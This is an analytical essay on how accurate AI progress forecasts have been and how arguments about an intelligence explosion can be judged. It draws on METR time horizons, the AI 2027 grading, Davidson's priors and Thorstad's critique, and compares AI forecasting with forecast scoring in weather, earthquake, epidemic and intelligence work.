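Since 2022, forecasters have tended to underestimate how well AI would do on tests, but some forecasts were too high. In a survey about 2025, respondents expected AI to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the same survey's respondents underestimated AI's score on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by about 20 points.

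### A straight line from March 2025

How would someone have done by ignoring the experts and extending METR's first chart? When METR published it in March 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% time horizon of about one hour. The data since 2019 gave a doubling time of seven months, while the newest models pointed to about four. Here are both lines, starting from one hour in February 2025, when Anthropic released the model:

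| Model | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3.3 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 4 hours | 11 hours | 16 hours |

The four-month line was never wrong by more than a factor of 1.5, which is within the usual error of METR's measurements. It was far more accurate than the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to the same kind of data. METR changed its tasks in January 2026, so the comparison is rough, but the long-run line was too low by a factor of four, and no plausible correction would make it accurate.

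In March 2025, though, the four-month line was the riskier choice, because it was based on little more than a year of data. Todd recalls that it was unclear at the time whether the faster growth would last or return to the older rate, and that his forecasts often fell halfway between the two. A simple extrapolation has few parameters to adjust, but the forecaster still has to decide where the trend begins.

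### Biological anchors after six years

Cotra's biological anchors report, a longer-range forecast, assumed that better methods would halve the compute needed for a given ability every two to three years. The recent estimate of threefold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency implies a halving every seven or eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years reduces the compute needed by a factor of 16, while threefold yearly growth reduces it by a factor of about 59,000. An error in one growth rate can therefore make a long-range date badly wrong even when the rest of the argument is sound.

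In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for the arrival of transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* could only compare the original date with newer forecasts, because transformative AI hasn't arrived. So far, only the forecast's assumptions about inputs have been properly tested.

### AI 2027 against events

AI 2027 is easier to grade because its predictions for 2025 and 2026 were specific. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project checked its own forecast by comparing 15 numerical predictions with what had happened. It gave each prediction a pace, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast as predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65%.

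That figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule, so counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred to average over categories because they thought compute was a less important sign of progress. The result for time horizons also depends on which version of the forecast is used. They were growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical run of the original model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in the mislabelled graph that had circulated with the scenario.

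The results were mixed. The scenario predicted that SWE-bench Verified scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Todd notes that Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year in September 2026, when the scenario had the leading company earning $38 billion. Citing the authors' August update, Todd puts overall progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace.

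Outsiders reached similar figures, which suggests that the authors didn't grade themselves generously. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found in September 2025 that progress was "roughly one month behind the scenario". A reader pointed out that the scenario was less than six months old, so a month's delay meant progress was 20 to 25% slower than predicted. Johannes Haus, a consultant who tracks 66 testable claims from the scenario, estimated a pace of about 70% of the scenario's until late 2026, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track* (2026).

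The scenario's predictions about how society would respond have been less accurate. It predicted a 30% rise in the stock market and a 10,000-person protest against AI in Washington, and neither happened. These errors also matter for the scenario's dates, because investment and regulation both affect how fast companies can develop AI.

Nobody can yet grade the scenario's most distinctive claim, that AI research takes off during 2027. That year is the stated mode, or most likely year, and the stated medians were somewhat later, so a takeoff in 2029 would not contradict the stated probabilities. The closest thing to an early test is METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. If METR is right about how much of the speed-up AI caused, the acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario.

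But the same group's August 2026 model had given a speed-up of this size less than a 4% chance. The group's scenario was therefore a success and its model a failure on the same event, so citing only one of them would misrepresent the group's forecasting record.

### What the changing dates reveal

In 2026, LEAP's organisers repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of those who answered both times stayed within one level of their first answer.

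The panel also gave dates for AGI (artificial general intelligence), which the organisers defined as AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. The median expert put an 80% chance on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute gives no earlier answers to this question, so we can't tell how far the panel's AGI date moved as its view of AI's importance changed.

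Forecasters can reasonably change their forecasts, but today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who expects to raise a forecast next month should therefore raise it now.

The rule also limits how often large reversals should happen. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 4% chance and later raises 20 of them to 50%. If the later probabilities are right, about ten of those 20 events will happen, but the original forecasts implied only four among all 100. At most eight of the 100 should ever reach 50%. In general, a probability that starts at p should reach a higher value q no more than p/q of the time.

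For the August model, this means that a speed-up given less than a 4% chance should have less than an 8% chance of later looking more likely than not. One such reversal could be bad luck, but the group also moved its dates years later in 2025 and years earlier in 2026, which makes the reversal look more like overconfidence. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows the same pattern among other forecasters. Almost all who changed their dates during 2025 moved them later, and all who did so between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

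Reversals in both directions suggest that the AI Futures Project mainly needed to give wider ranges. The tournament forecasters mostly underestimated AI progress, so someone who noticed this in 2025 could have improved their next forecasts by assuming faster progress.

### What gets counted

Conclusions about the accuracy of past AI forecasts can depend on which forecasts are assessed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest" public predictions, and only one of the five settled so far came true. The failures include predictions that AI would outsmart any human by the end of 2025 and that radiologists would be obsolete. Todd looked mostly at benchmark scores and revenue, and concluded that almost everyone's forecasts had been too low. Both findings can be right, because predictions tend to become famous for being extreme, while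 a panel's median leaves out the extremes.

A fairer method is to fix the list of forecasts in advance and grade all of them. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, has done this since 2018 with its predictions for the following year. Of 69 predictions, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 failed. The grading is public, but the same people choose the questions and grade the predictions. The predictions also have no stated probabilities, so we can't tell whether 33 out of 69 is a good score, because that depends on how likely each prediction was to come true.

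There are also fewer independent tests than forecasts. If the four AI results in the tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If they all depended on whether AI progress was fast, that chance could have been as high as 2.3%, the probability of the least likely one. The first figure would be overwhelming evidence of bad forecasting, while the second would be much weaker evidence. The right figure is probably much closer to the second, because the same models and methods drove all four results. For the same reason, a forecaster who correctly predicts five benchmarks in a year of fast progress may have made only one good guess.

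The biggest gap in the record is in long-range forecasts. Luke Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed past attempts to forecast at least ten years ahead in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and found that he could learn surprisingly little from them. Many were too vague to grade, few included probabilities, and there was usually no simple baseline for judging whether a success had been difficult. The recent AI tournaments have fixed much of this by using precise questions and comparing the answers with trend lines, but they don't have ten-year results yet.

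### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

A simple calculation shows how much a good year or two should increase trust in a ten-year forecast. Suppose we consider three possibilities:

- A trend will last ten years (30%).
- It will last three years and then flatten (40%).
- It is flattening already (30%).

A two-year forecast that extends the trend has a 90% chance of success if growth continues for ten more years or for three, and a 20% chance if it slows immediately. If the forecast succeeds, the chance of a ten-year trend rises from 30% to 0.27/0.69, or 39%, because an immediate slowdown becomes less likely. The success doesn't help distinguish ten more years of growth from three, because it was equally likely in both cases.

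Kurzweil's record suggests similar caution, since his predictions scored respectably at ten years but poorly at twenty. The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks such as human extinction and found correlations close to zero. We therefore can't settle the argument about the distant future by asking the people who best predicted last year's benchmark results. The near-zero correlations don't show that accurate short-range forecasters are bad at long-range forecasting, because nobody knows the long-range answers yet.

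To trust a claim that the trend itself will change, we need a different kind of success. After one year, AI 2027's accelerating curve was only about 20% above an ordinary exponential with the same starting point and first doubling. By April 2026, the accelerating curve gave an 80% time horizon of 2.9 hours and the exponential gave 2.2 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours, which is closer to the accelerating curve, but an exponential that doubles every four months comes nearly as close, at 2.8 hours. With measurements this noisy, we couldn't tell from a year of accurate forecasts whether the trend was speeding up or had been slightly faster all along.

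A few forecasts address the speed-up itself, and they will test the fourth claim much better than another year of benchmark scores. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed by 2029. According to Newsroom America, the institute has since put a 26% chance on a "fast year" driven by automated research by the end of 2027.

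The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. For one of them, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists.

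## Can arguments about an unprecedented event be judged on their merits?

Nobody has a track record of forecasting intelligence explosions, because none has happened. Some sceptics conclude that nobody can put a meaningful probability on one. Others say the claim is so bold that it needs exceptional evidence, which its supporters haven't produced. Supporters reply that anyone can make a new event look impossible by comparing it with the wrong past events.

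### Do the probabilities mean anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, wrote about the chance that AI will cause human extinction, but much of their reasoning applies to any unprecedented event. They see only three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it:

- Count similar cases, as insurers do with car accidents.
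- Calculate from a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extend the pattern to large ones.
- Point to the forecaster's record on other questions.

They argue that all three kinds of support fail for forecasts of extinction caused by AI. No past event is similar enough, nobody has a tested theory, and success on other questions may not carry over. For example, we wouldn't believe someone with an excellent record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year. A stated probability may therefore be only a guess, and "probabilities carry no authority by themselves".

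A forecaster's track record is even less useful for rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, this affects only one forecast in a hundred, and each error barely changes the score. With a standard scoring rule, it would take roughly 100 million forecasts to be confident that the better forecaster would score higher.

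The estimates also vary widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster said 0.38%.

These objections are strongest for extinction and weakest for the kind of forecast that compute trends support. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones if the outcome is clearly defined. Jack Clark's estimate of a 60% chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 isn't a rare-event forecast, and we'll know the outcome in about two years. An intelligence explosion falls between these cases. It has no precedent, but researchers have measured some of the quantities that would drive one, and economists have modeled it. Nobody has tested those models, though, and changing one input moved Cunningham and colleagues' estimate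 from one side of the threshold to the other. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no one can use this evidence to justify an estimate of 20% over one of 30%.

But the same uncertainty counts against a confident low number. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that they also say restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is itself a judgement about probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by putting the burden of evidence on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That may be a good rule for governments, but it doesn't make the event any less likely. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, defended using probabilities for rare and unique events, including in policy.

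### Do bold claims need stronger evidence?

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) starts from the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Thorstad calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior probability, meaning that it is unlikely before we look at the detailed evidence. The paper applies this standard to the claim that AI's general intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by as much as ours exceeds a mouse's. Supporters therefore have to show both that the acceleration could start and that it would last.

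Population growth is Thorstad's example of an acceleration that didn't last. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and under a 1960 model, the population would become infinite by 2026 if the pattern continued. Growth has since slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad then examines the evidence that supporters offer. Chalmers supported the assumption that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He argued that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been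 more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Both objections are sound and leave Chalmers's assumption with almost no support.

Thorstad's case against Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* is less clear. Bostrom's model is

rate of improvement = design effort / difficulty

Difficulty here means the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom supposed that AI had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that difficulty is inversely proportional to intelligence. Once AI supplied the effort itself, effort would rise in proportion to intelligence. The rate of improvement would then be proportional to intelligence squared, and intelligence would reach infinity in finite time.

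Thorstad points out that the research effort wasn't constant. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. But if the number doubled every two years, a doubling in 2014 added about 3 million times as many transistors as one in 1971, so the effort per extra transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Bostrom's conclusion therefore holds if intelligence is proportional to the number of transistors, but it fails if each doubling adds the same amount of intelligence, because the effort per unit of intelligence then rose 18-fold.

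Thorstad argued for the second view. If the first were right, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in the past 50 years, but in chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains. Thorstad added that nobody had offered a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, introduced a year later, grows exponentially, but the same results look like steady gains on another scale. This part of the argument can't be settled until people agree on what "twice as intelligent" means. The newer economic models avoid the problem by using algorithmic efficiency, which has a clear unit.

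The burden of proof also depends on how much someone claims. The claim that several years of AI progress could fit into a few months needs far less evidence than the claim that a machine could be as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. Thorstad says that weaker claims about economic growth, though contentious, deserve serious consideration.

### How heavy is the burden?

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, begins with the same reaction as many sceptics, that the claim sounds too wild. He suggests turning that feeling into a prior. If a founder says a start-up will be the next Google, the prior comes from the huge number of start-ups that didn't become Google. We can then ask what makes this one different.

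Bayes' rule makes the burden exact:

final odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it's false. Karnofsky gave a 15 to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history. If humanity's past and future contain 1,000 to 100,000 centuries, the prior probability that any one of them is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Raising a prior of 1 in 1,000 to 15% requires a likelihood ratio of about 180, and raising a prior of 1 in 100,000 to 15% requires about 18,000.

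Karnofsky argues that the true prior is near or above the top of that range because this century is already unusual. For example, the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history. That is a fair point, but Karnofsky doesn't say how much it should raise the prior.

The claim that transformative AI will arrive by 2100, which Karnofsky considered about two-thirds likely, requires much weaker evidence. Karnofsky took the prior from Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), which estimates a 20% probability by 2100 based on little more than how long and how hard people have tried to build such AI. Going from 20% to two thirds requires a likelihood ratio of only 8.

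Karnofsky also considers the objection that the world economy has grown by only a few per cent a year for two centuries. Over thousands of years, however, growth has mostly sped up, and one Open Philanthropy analysis found that extending that pattern gives explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky treats this as a reason not to dismiss explosive growth rather than as a forecast, and the extrapolation doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

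Karnofsky's reply succeeds against anyone who dismisses advanced AI this century just because it would be a huge change. It gives less support to the claim that AI will speed up its own development, because most of these priors concern when AI will arrive, not what happens afterward.

### Which past events count?

The result of that calculation depends on the source of the prior, which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued about for two decades. Hanson favours what psychologists call the outside view, which means predicting a case from the record of similar cases, over the inside view, which means predicting it from its own details.

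In a 2005 mailing list exchange (*Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*), Yudkowsky said that no past situation was similar enough to AI to permit an outside view, and that people tend to pick their analogies after deciding on the answer. Hanson replied that AI still belonged to a class, that of events whose predictors said nothing else was similar. Yudkowsky also thought that nobody could predict the date with numbers, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024.

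Other people have proposed very different classes:

| Past events | What they suggest about an explosion |
|---|---|
| Beliefs in the coming of a new world | It won't happen |
| The arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry | Growth can jump to a faster rate with little warning |
| Research in other industries | Progress slows unless research effort keeps rising |
| Long-run economic growth, as Hanson read it in 1998 | Very fast growth from about 2150 |
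| Long-run economic growth, in the analysis Karnofsky cites | Very fast growth from 2043 to 2065 |

The first two rows come from Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, which calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". A blogger had claimed that beliefs in a new world had a success rate of 0%, while Hanson counted four real transitions. The last two rows both extend the long history of economic growth but are about a century apart. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, modelled that history with a slow mode and a fast one, so even people who agree on the past events can disagree about the pattern in them.

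In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky looks at causes instead. He argues that human thought helped produce Moore's law and that all the data come from human brains running at one speed, so progress should speed up if much faster minds did the work, though we can't calculate by how much. A reader replied that engineers already used ever more computing power to design chips, and needed it just to keep the doubling time constant.

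This argument was more productive than the one about classes because it was about something data can help answer, namely whether extra thinking power grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. Economists now study essentially this question by estimating r, the returns to research effort.

But causal reasoning has a poor record when nobody checks it. In 1965, I. J. Good reasoned from causes and thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not by 2000. *The Outside View isn't magic* describes two reasons people misjudge their own projects: their models leave things out, and they are systematically optimistic. Experience tends to correct the omissions but rarely the optimism, and forecasters of an unprecedented event don't get that experience.

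In *Parsing The Parable*, Hanson called the inside and outside views both valuable and "typically of roughly comparable value", and never claimed that the outside view should always win. In a comment on *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, Hanson said that the four transitions were meant to reveal deeper causes as well as a pattern in time. The two sides therefore agreed that causes matter but disagreed about whether those four transitions reveal any.

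Could a rule pick the right class and end the dispute? There are several obvious candidates, and each runs into trouble:

- **Use the most similar cases.** Farming resembles AI in its effect on growth but not as a technology. Deciding which resemblance matters requires a theory of what causes growth.
- **Use the narrowest class.** The narrowest class is AI systems that have taken over AI research, and it's empty.
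- **Average several classes.** The average depends on which classes someone lists. Anyone can lower it by adding three kinds of failed prophecy, or raise it by adding three inventions that worked.
- **Use the class that predicted best in the past.** This is the best of the four, and it works for technology costs, where there are thousands of forecasts to check. With four transitions, many different patterns will fit.

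None of these rules works without a judgement about causes. Forecasters can still limit cheating by defining the reference class before counting its successes, including failures in the class, and showing how the answer changes with other reasonable classes. If the answer ranges from "never" to "within 20 years", the reference classes haven't settled the question, and forecasters have to rely on the causal argument.

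### A prior from almost no information

A forecaster can avoid choosing a reference class by using only the fact that people have tried to build human-level AI and haven't yet succeeded. Laplace's rule of succession treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially assumes that all values of that chance are equally likely. After n failures, the probability that the next k trials also fail is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1).

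AI research is usually dated from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. Seventy years without it make the probability of success in the next ten years

1 − 71/81 = 10/81, or about 12%

The same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten years, or 99% in the first ten years if each month counts as a trial. Using months instead of years barely changes the current estimate, which is about 12% for the next decade either way. But the high starting probability still inflates that estimate.

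Davidson's solution is to start with a lower probability for the first trial. If that probability is 1/N, then in the simplest version of the method, the chance of success in the next k trials after n failures is

k/(N + n + k − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule. Davidson's central choice for yearly trials is 300, which gives 10/379, or 2.6%.

The choice of N still depends on reference classes. Davidson looked at 11 ambitious technologies that scientists set out to develop, which took a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out projects that failed. He also looked at famous mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians resolve about 1 in 170 a year. Davidson settled on a range of 100 to 1,000 for N and called all the arguments for it fairly weak. That range gives a probability of 0.9% to 5.6% for the next ten years.

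Years are also a poor measure of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1% increase in total research, or in the compute of the largest training run, as a trial. A year with faster growth then counts as more trials.

Davidson puts yearly growth in AI research at 11%, compared with 4.3% for US research as a whole, so each year of AI research counts as about 2.6 ordinary years. Going from one dollar's worth of compute in 1956 to the amount used for GPT-3 in 2020 took nearly 18 tenfold increases. Fivefold yearly growth since then adds about four more, and another ten years of it would add seven. Davidson treats one doubling of total research as worth about five doublings of compute, which makes N equal to 28 tenfold increases. The chance of success over those ten years is then 7/(28 + 22 + 7), or 12%.

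The table applies both methods to the ten years from the end of 2026:

| What counts as a trial | Laplace's rule | Davidson's central N |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 12% | 2.6% |
| Growth in AI research | 12% | 5% |
| Growth in compute, fivefold a year | 24% | 12% |
| Growth in compute, 2.5-fold a year | 15% | 7% |

The highest figure is nine times the lowest, although all are based on the same fact that nobody has built AGI. In 2021, Davidson combined the different ways of counting, allowed some chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%.

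Even a small initial belief that AGI is impossible can change the result. Suppose we assign a 20% probability to AGI being impossible and 80% to Laplace's rule. Under Laplace's rule, 70 failures in a row are very unlikely, so observing them raises the probability that AGI is impossible to about 95%. If N is 300 instead, 70 failures are unsurprising, and the probability rises only to 24%. Davidson used a similar example to argue against Laplace's rule in the discussion of *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*.

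None of these priors accounts for how good AI has become. Davidson warned in 2021 that this made the near-term figures too high, because the AI of the time was far from AGI. The omission may now make them too low, since the calculation treats AI that completes 12-hour programming tasks the same as AI that can't write a sentence. The priors are useful for countering the claim that AGI within ten years is almost impossible, but they are a poor substitute for the evidence gathered since.

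A prior like this is no help in forecasting an intelligence explosion. AI has contributed substantially to AI research for perhaps a year or two. After one year without an explosion, Laplace's rule would give a 10/12, or 83%, chance of one in the next ten years. The figure is high only because we have so little data. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* warns that the rule performs worst in cases like this, when the record is short and we have other reasons to expect a long wait.

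### Religion, science fiction and company interests

Some critics attack the origins of the forecasts rather than their claims. Religious-sounding passages are easy to find. Thorstad quotes Kurzweil's prediction that technology will turn even death into "a soluble problem", and a 2001 text in which Yudkowsky called reaching the singularity as fast as possible "the Interim Meaning of Life".

The resemblance gives us a reason to discount enthusiasm. Many people may hold a comforting or exciting belief without good evidence, so the number of believers shows little about whether it is true. But the resemblance doesn't show whether r is above 1. Rejecting a claim just because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy.

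Resemblance to science fiction is no better as a test. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and the physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, a year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists could have dismissed the idea as a fantasy about a world-changing weapon, but in 1939 they measured how many neutrons a splitting uranium atom releases. They found that it was more than one, so a chain reaction was possible. They could test this important premise of the argument even though nobody had ever set off a chain reaction.

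Company interests are a more serious concern. Two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, Salvaggio (2026) noted in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the company was aiming for a $1.4 trillion valuation and had redacted the most useful evidence behind METR's estimates. Both facts are relevant to how far we should trust those estimates.

Under Bayes' rule, a statement is weaker evidence if the speaker would be likely to make it even when it's false. Suppose a company says that AI has doubled the pace of its research, and we previously thought there was a 50% chance of this. If the company would say so 90% of the time when it's true and 5% of the time when it's false, the statement should raise our probability to 95%. If the company's interests would lead it to say so 45% of the time when it's false, our probability should rise only to 67%. Once outsiders can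 check the data, the company's honesty matters much less.

Someone with a stake in the outcome can also mislead with true statements by leaving out inconvenient facts. So a company's motives are a good reason to ask for the missing data, even when everything it has published is correct. Expert probabilities that rest on judgement call for similar caution. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, so a survey of researchers probably overstates how convincing others would find the evidence.

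None of this applies to an argument that readers can check for themselves. Open Philanthropy had funded work on AI risk before it published Davidson's report, but anyone can redo Davidson's calculations with a different N. Salvaggio also makes an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives, citing a study in which AI agents worked on the research questions of unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they kept following approaches that had clearly failed. This is evidence against full automation in the near future, and it would be just as strong if Anthropic had published the study.

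### What can be judged, and how well

We can judge without any data whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Good ignores diminishing returns, so his conclusion doesn't follow. The economists' conclusion does: once AI does all the research, an r that stays above 1 implies acceleration, unless something else limits progress.

Mathematics can also reveal assumptions hidden in a formula. Economists often assume that AI ability, A, grows at a rate proportional to a power of A. In such models, any growth faster than exponential takes A to infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this result comes from the choice of formula. If A instead grows at a rate of A × log A, its growth is still faster than exponential, but A never reaches infinity.

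Premises about measurable quantities can be judged as well as the measurements allow. We can judge claims about the growth of training compute quite well, but claims about r only poorly, because some published ranges for r include values on both sides of 1. Better data could narrow those ranges, so a sceptic and a supporter who disagree about r can at least agree on what evidence would change their minds.

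Analogies are harder to judge. The human brain proves that general intelligence is physically possible, and farming and industry prove that growth rates can jump. But we can't get a number from an analogy unless both cases have the same cause. Someone who argues that brilliant AI researchers could manage with few experiments, as some brilliant scientists have, needs to show that AI research is a field where this can happen.

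The final probability is the hardest part to judge. One check is whether it is consistent with the forecaster's other estimates, though consistent estimates can still be wrong. Karnofsky gave about two chances in three to transformative AI by 2100. If that happened, he gave at least 50% to humans soon ceasing to be the main force in world events, and if that happened too, at least 50% to a lasting galaxy-wide civilisation. Multiplying these gives at least 33% for the first two steps and 17% for all three, roughly in line with his stated 15 to 30% for the most important century.

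Another check is to ask what someone would have to believe to assign an extreme probability. To give an intelligence explosion a 99% chance, they would have to be almost certain that r is high enough, that a shortage of experiments won't prevent it and that companies will keep going. A 0.1% chance would require near certainty that at least one of these is false. The published evidence doesn't justify either kind of certainty, but reasonable people can still differ widely between these extremes.

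## Do AI forecasts meet the standards of other fields?

People who forecast storms, epidemics and earthquakes use different standards for deciding when to trust a forecast, mainly because they differ in how soon and how often they learn what happened. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, while an engineer who plans for an earthquake that strikes once in 10,000 years will probably never find out. AI forecasts cover the same range, from next year's chip sales, which are fairly easy to check, to an intelligence explosion, which would happen once, if at all.

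### Fields that can keep score

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, proposed a way to score probability forecasts. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry.

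A score means little without a baseline. In 1884 John Finley of the US Army's Signal Corps forecast whether tornadoes would strike various districts and was right 96.6% of the time. Critics pointed out that someone who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Meteorologists now usually report skill:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average score / baseline's average score)

The baseline might be how often it rains at that time of year. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who always says "30%" gets an average Brier score of 0.21. A forecaster who averages 0.14 has a skill of one third, and one who averages 0.25 has negative skill. For AI, the natural baseline is a line through recent results. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat it.

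Earthquake forecasters have far fewer chances to test their forecasts. Six earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck near Parkfield, California, between 1857 and 1966, roughly 22 years apart on average. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) predicted another around 1988, with 95% confidence that it would come before 1993. It came in 2004. They were right to name the place, size and date in advance, and they had a physical reason to expect a repeat, but six earthquakes were too few to show how regular the pattern was.

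In 2007 seismologists set up the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) to test forecasts under common rules. Forecasters divide a region into small cells and state how many earthquakes of each size they expect in each cell. They hand the forecast, or the program that produces it, to a testing centre and can't adjust it afterwards. The centre scores every forecast with the same statistical tests and earthquake catalogue.

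*Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) test of earthquake forecasts in California* (Lee, Turcotte and colleagues, 2011) describes the trial that led to CSEP. Six participants submitted nine complete forecasts covering 7,682 cells for the years 2006 to 2010. The region had 31 earthquakes large enough to count in that period, but 17 were a large earthquake in Mexico and others associated with it, so the five years produced far fewer than 31 independent tests. AI forecasters have the same problem when a year of rapid AI progress settles several benchmark questions at once.

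Epidemic forecasters can score their forecasts every week, but people change their behaviour in response to the epidemic and sometimes to the forecast. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, run by Nicholas Reich's group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, collected forecasts from dozens of teams in one format, with ranges as well as central estimates. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored 27 models that forecast deaths. About two thirds beat a naive baseline, and a combination of all the eligible forecasts was the most consistently accurate.

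Forecasts of cases did worse, especially when people most needed them. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) found that ranges meant to contain the outcome 95% of the time contained it less than half the time while the big waves were growing. The forecasting teams had weekly data and a well-understood mechanism of infection. Their results give AI forecasters a reason to doubt that they will spot a change in trend as it happens.

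Epidemic researchers also have a checklist for reporting forecasts, EPIFORGE, which Pollett, Johansson and colleagues published in 2021. Researchers who follow its 19 items define what they are forecasting, say whether they made the forecast in real time or afterwards, describe the data and assumptions, and explain how they tested accuracy. Following the checklist doesn't guarantee that a forecast is right, but it lets outsiders find out if it is wrong. Most AI forecasters could follow it with little effort.

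### Fields that can't wait for the answer

Intelligence analysts often have to report before anyone can know whether they are right, using sources that may be incomplete or deceptive. In 1951 a US estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw such estimates, later asked the people who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

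Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets rules to prevent this. When US analysts write "likely", they must mean a chance of 55 to 80%, and "very likely" means 80 to 95%. They must also describe the quality of their sources, separate information from assumptions, consider alternatives and explain why a judgement has changed. They can't state their confidence in the evidence and the probability of the event in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Reports need to include the definitions of these terms, because organisations define them differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, uses "likely" for at least 66%, so it wouldn't call a 60% chance likely, though a US intelligence analyst would.

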